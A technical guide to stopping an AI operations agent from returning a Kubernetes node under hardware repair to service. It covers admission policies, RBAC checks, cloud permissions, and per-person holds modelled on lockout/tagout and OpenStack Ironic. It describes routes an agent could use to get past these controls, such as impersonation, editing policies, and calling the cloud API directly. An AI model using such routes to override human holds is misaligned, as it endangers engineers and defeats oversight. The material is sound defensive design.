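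The `nodes/proxy` permission needs special care because it sounds harmless but lets its holder run commands in any container on the node (Kubernetes, 2026). Commands sent straight to the kubelet also bypass admission. Monitoring programs have often needed this permission to read a kubelet's metrics. Since version 1.36, narrower permissions for reading metrics and health information have been stable, so an agent that only reads that data no longer needs `nodes/proxy`. Switching to them requires updating old roles and any monitoring program that still relies on the broad permission.

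**Direct assignment.** The scheduler normally chooses a node after a pod exists, so a policy can refuse new pods that already name one. The policy has to exempt kubelets, because they create the API server's copies of static pods. DaemonSets still work, because the scheduler now places their pods too. The agent also shouldn't be able to create pod bindings, which the scheduler uses to assign pods to nodes.

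The policy must cover more than the agent's account, because if the agent edits checkout's Deployment, a Kubernetes controller creates the resulting pods under its own account. A built-in policy also can't look up whether the chosen node is cordoned, so it has to block direct assignment to every node, which some teams will find too disruptive. A webhook that looks up the node would be more precise, but it adds another program that can fail.

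For a physical machine, it is simpler for Dana to disable the kubelet before switching the machine off. After the next boot, Kubernetes can't start pods there by any route. Dana can test the card's basic connection with the kubelet disabled but has to enable it again to test the card with Kubernetes' own networking.

**The cloud provider.** Kubernetes' admission control doesn't apply to requests sent directly to the cloud provider. If node-7 is a virtual machine, the agent's cloud role shouldn't allow it to restart, stop or delete machines, or at least not machines marked as under repair. If only marked machines are protected, the agent also mustn't be able to remove the mark. The administrator should also check what the agent can do through the machine it runs on, since pods can sometimes use that machine's cloud identity.

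Deletion protection also helps, but it may not stop the provider's own automatic repair or scaling. Dana may need to pause those for node-7, and the provider then won't automatically replace the machine if it really fails. For a physical server, the equivalent is to keep the remote management controller's password from the agent.

### A test before opening the machine

Dana can check most of this from a terminal in a few minutes. The commands below don't change anything in the cluster:

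```
AGENT=system:serviceaccount:ai-agents:ops

# Compare Dana's username with the name on the cordon
kubectl auth whoami
kubectl get node node-7 -o yaml

# See what is still running on the machine
kubectl get pods -A --field-selector spec.nodeName=node-7

# This should succeed
kubectl uncordon node-7 --dry-run=server

# This should fail
kubectl uncordon node-7 --dry-run=server --as=$AGENT

# These should all answer "no"
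kubectl auth can-i delete nodes/node-7 --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i impersonate users/dana@example.com --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i patch validatingadmissionpolicies --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i patch validatingadmissionpolicybindings --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i create nodes --subresource=proxy --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i create pods --subresource=binding --as=$AGENT
```

Dana's own uncordon is a control. If the API server refuses both uncordons, the cordon may belong to someone else, or the policy may be broken.

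Only the message "cordoned by dana@example.com" shows that the ownership rule blocked the agent's request. The API server also returns "forbidden" if Dana lacks permission to impersonate the agent, or if RBAC denies the agent's patch. It rejects dry runs when a webhook doesn't declare that it handles them safely, and that failure can be mistaken for the ownership rule working.

If the cluster has several API servers, Dana's commands may all reach one while another has an old copy of the policy files. An administrator can check for this by comparing the hashes of each server's files, which Kubernetes publishes as a metric. If the company has a rule against direct assignment, Dana should also submit a harmless pod description that names node-7, again as a dry run under the agent's account. The server should refuse it.

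These commands can't test the cloud provider's permissions, so Dana must check the agent's role there separately. They also test only the account named in the first line, so Dana should repeat them for every other agent with access to the cluster.

If a check fails and nobody can fix it before the repair, Dana can leave the kubelet disabled or keep the machine off the production network until the work is done. Otherwise, Dana should repeat the two uncordon tests and list the pods on node-7 again before each power-off, since someone may have changed a role or policy.

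## How can several people hold one node, and who frees it when a holder is away?

The ownership rule stores only one name on node-7, so Dana's uncordon still reopens the node while Lee is working on the fan. To prevent this, Dana and Lee each need a hold, a recorded claim by one party that the node must stay out of service. The node stays closed while any hold remains, and each person removes only their own. Kubernetes has no such record for nodes, but several other systems have solved the same problem.

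### Ironic's maintenance entries

OpenStack is open-source software for running clouds, and its Ironic component manages physical servers. Ironic marks a server as under maintenance with a true-or-false field and a free-text reason, much like a cordon with a note attached.

OpenStack's *Node Maintenance*, a 2026 design specification, lists the problems with that field. Ironic doesn't record who set it or who cleared it. An operator's repair, a failure that Ironic detected and a legal hold all look the same, so some operators start the reason with a code such as `HW_ERR`. Permission checks can't use those codes, and the code disappears when anyone clears the field. A customer renting a server can't place a hold without administrator permissions. If two parties need the server out of service, the second reason overwrites the first, and whoever finishes first ends the maintenance for both.

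The specification replaces the single reason with a table in Ironic's database. Each row records one hold's type and reason, who placed it and when, and that user's project, which is OpenStack's name for a group of users who share resources. Operators can choose the type `hardware_failure` or `operator_hold`. Ironic reserves `fault` for problems it detects itself and `legacy` for holds that people place with the old commands.

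The old field stays and is true exactly while at least one row exists. Ironic would change the row and the field in the same database transaction, so the field is never false while a hold exists. Programs that only read the field keep working.

Each hold also has a scope, which is the rank of whoever placed it. Ironic works out the scope from the login, so a caller can't claim a higher one. The scope decides who may release the hold:

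| Who placed the hold | Who may release it |
|---|---|
| A system administrator | Any system administrator |
| A member of the project that owns the server | Members of that project, and system administrators |
| A member of the project that rents the server | Members of that project, the server's owner, and system administrators |

The `legacy` and `fault` types are exceptions, and anyone with permission to clear maintenance can release those.

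A caller can ask to release every hold on a server at once, but the request succeeds only if the caller is allowed to release all of them. Otherwise Ironic releases none and returns an error listing the holds that blocked the request. The old `maintenance unset` command would follow the same rule, so a script that used to remove a colleague's hold without warning would instead fail with an error listing that hold.

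### Would those entries protect Lee?

If Dana and Lee are on the same team, either can by default release the other's hold if they have permission to release holds, because OpenStack treats the project as the boundary of trust. An administrator can add a one-line policy, described in the specification as "lockout/tagout style", that lets only the user who placed a hold remove it.

Even with that policy, Lee may not get a hold. Ironic would allow only one hold for each combination of server, type, scope and project, much like giving a whole factory crew one padlock. A broken network card and a broken fan are both `hardware_failure`, so Lee's request would fail with a conflict error. Lee could choose `operator_hold` instead, but a third colleague would then have no type left to use.

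The Ironic developers returned to this restriction on 24 August because operators' scripts often set maintenance on the same server repeatedly. According to the meeting log (OpenDev, 2026), they agreed that Ironic should accept an exact repeat, including the same reason, without changing anything. A repeat with a different reason would still fail. This suits scripts, but if Lee repeats Dana's request and both give "maintenance" as the reason, Lee sees a success message but has no hold. `kubectl cordon` has the same flaw. The developers also considered advising operators to keep their reasons generic, which would make accidental matches like Dana and Lee's more likely.

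The design grew out of the "Power lockout/tagout" item in OpenStack's *2026.2 Project Work Items* (2026). The aim was to stop automated Ironic processes and project members from changing a server's power state, as a physical lockout does. The team planned to settle the design during that release cycle but thought it might not start on the code.

Work had started by 20 May, when a developer proposed nine draft patches labelled "LOTO" (OpenDev chat log, 2026). The patches were still in review at the August meeting, in the week of the feature freeze for 2026.2. OpenStack's *Current Series Release Notes*, which cover the following release, didn't list the new entries as of 28 November. The patches could have been added to 2026.2 late, so an operator should check that the `maintenance add` command exists before planning around it. The power lock needs a further specification.

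Those release notes also describe a security flaw in the old field. Ironic has a specific permission for setting maintenance, but it didn't check that permission when a general request to update the server changed the field. With the default policy, this let a member of the project renting the server change its maintenance state. Restricting who can release a hold therefore requires a permission check on every type of request that can release it.

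### Reasons, labels and leases

CoreWeave, a cloud provider, runs Kubernetes clusters in which a node can be cordoned for several reasons at once. Its `cwic node cordon` command sets the AdminTemporaryFailure condition on the node, with a reason and a message. The company's automation treats this as a deliberate cordon and leaves it in place. When the operator clears the condition, other active reasons can keep the node cordoned. Dana's hold is therefore separate from the provider's, but Dana and Lee would both use the same condition.

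If either holder rebooted the machine, both would lose their hold, because a reboot clears AdminTemporaryFailure. A plain `kubectl cordon` survives a reboot on an ordinary cluster, but CoreWeave nodes uncordon themselves when they boot. Dana has to boot node-7 to test the network card, so the cordon would disappear just when the node could start receiving pods. For longer isolation, CoreWeave recommends a custom taint, which lasts as long as the Node object does.

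MinIO's AIStor storage software does the opposite. According to MinIO's *Node Maintenance*, it saves a cordon to storage and reapplies it at every start until an operator uncordons the server, so that the server doesn't rejoin by accident during maintenance. This cordon covers only MinIO's own service and doesn't affect where Kubernetes places other pods.

Labels are a lighter way to keep claims separate. DataCore's *Node Cordon and Drain Operations* describes them for a product based on Mayastor, a storage system for Kubernetes. An operator has to supply a label both to cordon a node and to uncordon it, so Dana could use `dana-card` and Lee `lee-fan`. Judging from the commands, the node stays cordoned until the last label is removed, though DataCore doesn't say so explicitly. A label identifies a claim but doesn't prove who made it. An agent with access to the tool could run a command to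 list the node's labels, then remove both.

Some Kubernetes add-ons create an object for each maintenance job. With Medik8s' *Node Maintenance Operator (NMO)*, Dana creates a NodeMaintenance object with the node's name and a reason, and NMO cordons the node and evicts its pods. Deleting the object uncordons the node. Medik8s describes no check on who deletes it, so any account with permission to delete these objects can end Dana's repair. Mellanox's *maintenance operator* works similarly but also limits how many nodes can be in maintenance at once.

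Red Hat's *Request Node Leases prior to configuration and software updates* proposed a stricter rule for OpenShift, under which every program would have to obtain a lease on a node before updating, rebooting, powering off or deleting it. The proposal gives a reason close to OSHA's, that restoring power while an administrator is handling the machine is a health and safety issue. Red Hat closed it as obsolete, with nobody assigned to the work.

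A lease has one holder at a time, so Lee would have to wait for Dana to finish. It also works only among programs that request it. An agent that runs `kubectl uncordon` without requesting the lease would succeed unless something else stopped it. Similarly, copies of kured, a program that reboots nodes after system updates, share a lock so that they take turns, but the lock has no effect on anyone else. Kured records whether a node was cordoned before the reboot and, if so, leaves it cordoned afterwards. But if Lee cordons the node after kured has cordoned it, kured can't detect this and will uncordon the node.

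| Design | Who may release | Several holders? | After a reboot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic's proposed entries | Same project or a higher rank | Yes, but one per type and project | Stays |
| `cwic node cordon` | No owner check documented | Separate from the provider's reasons | Cleared |
| Custom taint | Anyone who can patch the node | Yes, with different keys | Stays |
| Mayastor labels | No owner check documented | Apparently, one per label | Not documented |
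| AIStor cordon | No owner check documented | No | Applied again at start-up |
| NodeMaintenance object | Anyone who can delete it | Not documented | Stays |
| OpenShift's proposed lease | Its holder | No | Stays until released or expired |

Taints let several people hold a node without running an extra program. If Dana and Lee each add a taint with a different key, the scheduler keeps ordinary pods away until both are gone. Medik8s is moving its repair programs toward this approach. According to Red Hat's *Common Cordon Across Medik8s Remediators*, each program should have its own key, and one that currently also sets the shared cordon flag should stop doing so. Two careful engineers working without an agent may need only a taint each, though anyone who can patch the node can still remove both.

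### Building holds in Kubernetes

A company could build a proper version with a custom resource, which is a new kind of object that an administrator defines. Dana's hold might look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: example.com/v1
kind: NodeHold
metadata:
  name: node-7-dana
spec:
  nodeName: node-7
  holder: dana@example.com
  reason: Replacing the network card
```

An admission policy on these objects then needs one expression, which covers creating, editing and deleting a hold:

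```
request.operation == 'CREATE' ? object.spec.holder == request.userInfo.username :
request.operation == 'UPDATE' ? object.spec == oldObject.spec :
oldObject.spec.holder == request.userInfo.username
```

People can place holds only in their own name. Nobody can edit a hold afterwards, and only its holder can delete it. Lee's hold is a separate object called `node-7-lee`, so Lee and the other holder can't affect each other's holds.

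A hold does nothing by itself, so a small controller has to watch the holds and the nodes, and cordon any held node whose flag is false. It shouldn't evict pods, because people sometimes want a node closed but still running. Haja (2025), in *NMO Feature Request*, asked Medik8s for a cordon-only mode to investigate a node's health or prepare for maintenance without disturbing its pods. Dana can run `kubectl drain` separately to evict the pods.

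The controller shouldn't uncordon anything either, just as taking off the last padlock in a factory doesn't start the machine. Whoever finishes last deletes their hold, checks the node and runs `kubectl uncordon`.

With only these parts, the agent can still do damage by uncordoning node-7, because the scheduler may place waiting pods there before the controller cordons it again. The OpenShift controller that restores lost cordons has the same gap. The gap is normally short, perhaps well under a second, but if the controller has crashed, it lasts until someone restarts the controller.

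A second policy can close the interval by refusing the uncordon while a hold exists. Kubernetes' built-in policies can't search the cluster freely, but an administrator can supply them with a set of objects as parameters:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-uncordon-while-held.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  paramKind:
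    apiVersion: example.com/v1
    kind: NodeHold
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["nodes"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: is-an-uncordon
    expression: >-
      oldObject.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false) &&
      !object.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false)
  validations:
  - expression: "params.spec.nodeName != object.metadata.name"
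    messageExpression: "'node held by ' + params.spec.holder"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: no-uncordon-while-held.example.com
spec:
  policyName: no-uncordon-while-held.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
  paramRef:
    selector: {}
    parameterNotFoundAction: Allow
```

The empty selector means "every hold". When someone tries to uncordon a node, the API server evaluates the policy once for each hold in the cluster and refuses if any of them names that node. It reads the holds from a cache, so it could miss one that Dana placed a moment ago. Dana should place the hold, drain the node, and then test the refusal with a dry run, as before.

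This policy would replace the annotation rule's check on uncordoning. If both were in force and Lee finished last, Lee couldn't uncordon the node because the annotation would still contain Dana's name.

| Event | Owner annotation | Holds with a controller only | Holds with a controller and the uncordon policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uncordons node-7 during Dana's repair | Refused | Accepted, then reversed | Refused |
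| Dana uncordons node-7 while Lee is still working | Accepted | Accepted, then reversed | Refused |
| The agent had cordoned node-7 before Dana arrived | Dana has to take over the cordon | Dana adds a hold | Dana adds a hold |
| Someone deletes the Node object and node-7 registers again | The name and the cordon are gone | The controller cordons it again after an interval | The controller cordons it again after an interval |

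The last row shows an improvement: the holds are separate from the Node object, so they remain if the Node is deleted. In Ironic's design, deleting a server's record would also delete its holds.

Holds also take more work than the annotation, because the company has to write and run a controller. `kubectl cordon` alone no longer protects an engineer who forgets to create the hold, so a team would probably want a script that does both. The agent mustn't be able to delete the definition of the NodeHold type, because Kubernetes would then delete every hold too. Creating a hold takes a machine out of service, so an agent with permission to create holds could close half the cluster by mistake.

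The annotation is probably enough for a team whose engineers rarely work on the same node. Holds are worth the trouble when hardware, network and platform teams all work on the same nodes.

### When Dana has gone home

Dana finishes at six, forgets the hold and boards a plane. Node-7 works, checkout needs it, and nobody else can release it.

OSHA's lockout rule lets an employer have an absent worker's lock removed, but only with training and a documented procedure that is as safe as having the worker remove it. The employer must verify that the worker isn't at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker that the lock is gone, and make sure the worker knows before resuming work there.

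People have to do most of the checking before an absent holder's node is freed, because the API server can verify who is requesting the release but not whether Dana is still working on the machine. Dana's absence from the building proves less here than it would in a factory, since Dana might be testing node-7 over the network from home. Someone should inspect the machine, check it for open sessions, and phone Dana.

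The last requirement is the easiest for a company to forget. Suppose a colleague frees node-7 at seven, and Dana lands at ten, remembers one more test and restarts the machine remotely. The restart takes down any pods that have been scheduled there since seven. Releasing the hold should therefore send Dana a message automatically, and Dana should check the hold again before restarting or shutting down the machine.

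Admission control can at least keep the decision away from the agent and require two people. One person marks the hold with their own name in an annotation, and another deletes it. The deletion part of the earlier expression becomes:

```
oldObject.spec.holder == request.userInfo.username ||
('node-releasers' in request.userInfo.groups &&
 oldObject.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/release-requested-by']
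   .orValue(request.userInfo.username) != request.userInfo.username)
```

If nobody has requested a release, the expression fills in the caller's own name, the comparison fails and the hold stays. The policy on edits must also check that the annotation contains its writer's name and that the writer belongs to `node-releasers`. That group should contain only people. Otherwise, an agent could request the release and a tired engineer could approve it without a second person considering Dana's situation.

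Requiring two people to release a hold may be impractical at three in the morning for a company with one engineer on call. The company could let one person release a hold alone if they have to give a reason and the API server logs it. This is weaker than requiring two people, but if emergency release is too hard, engineers will delete the policy instead.

Ironic lets users with higher authority release a hold when its holder is away. If a customer's lease on a server ends while the customer still has a hold, the next customer can't release it, but the server's owner or a system administrator can. OpenStack recommends checking for leftover holds whenever a server changes hands. A company that switches on the asserter-only policy loses this option, because the policy as written makes no exception for an administrator, and someone would have to edit it to free the server.

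Planned absences are simpler. For a change of shift, OSHA requires an orderly transfer of protection from the outgoing worker to the incoming one. With holds, Lee creates a new one before Dana deletes the old one, so node-7 is never without protection. Lee has to create the hold personally, so the handover can't happen without Lee knowing. For a crew, OSHA lets an employer put one worker in charge of the group, but each member still attaches a personal lock, so a team leader's single hold for five technicians wouldn't be equivalent.

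### Should a hold expire?

A hold should not expire on its own, just as a padlock stays on until someone removes it. An expiry time would clear forgotten holds without involving anyone, but it would also reopen node-7 in the middle of a repair that overran, which is the accident the hold is supposed to prevent.

Kubernetes leases expire by design. As Red Hat's *Chapter 9. Lease* explains, the duration runs from the holder's last renewal. This suits a program that renews every few seconds, because a missed renewal probably means the program has crashed. If a program on Dana's laptop renewed the lease, closing the lid could end the hold while Dana was still at the rack.

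So the rule should probably depend on whether the holder is an agent or a person. An agent's hold can expire after an hour or so, since the agent can renew it and nobody gets an electric shock if it lapses. A person's hold should stay in place past its planned end. The controller can then message Dana and, if there is no answer, alert the people who can release the hold in an emergency.

### Upgrades and other automation

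A stale hold can interrupt a cluster upgrade. The upgrade program typically cordons each node, drains it, updates it and uncordons it. If Dana forgot a hold on node-7 last month, the final uncordon fails there, and the upgrade may stop with half the nodes on the old version. The node also costs money while it sits idle.

An upgrade program could avoid most of this by listing the holds before it starts. Under Red Hat's abandoned lease proposal, an administrator starting an upgrade would be warned about machines under maintenance, and one starting maintenance would be warned about an upgrade in progress. With that list, the program can skip node-7, finish the others and report that one node is left. Skipping is safer than waiting for the hold to clear, because waiting could delay a security fix on every other machine.

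Under the hold policy, programs that can't check for holds still work on nodes that have none. A maintenance tool that cordons with one account and uncordons with another fails every time under the owner rule, but with holds its uncordon fails only when someone is holding the node, and the error message includes that person's name.

Automation that takes nodes out of service for its own reasons should also place holds, and release only its own. In Ironic's design, the program that detects a power failure creates a `fault` entry and removes it once the server recovers. An operator's `hardware_failure` entry on the same server stays. If Dana's agent worked this way, it could release its own hold once the packet loss disappeared, and node-7 would stay closed until Dana and Lee released theirs.
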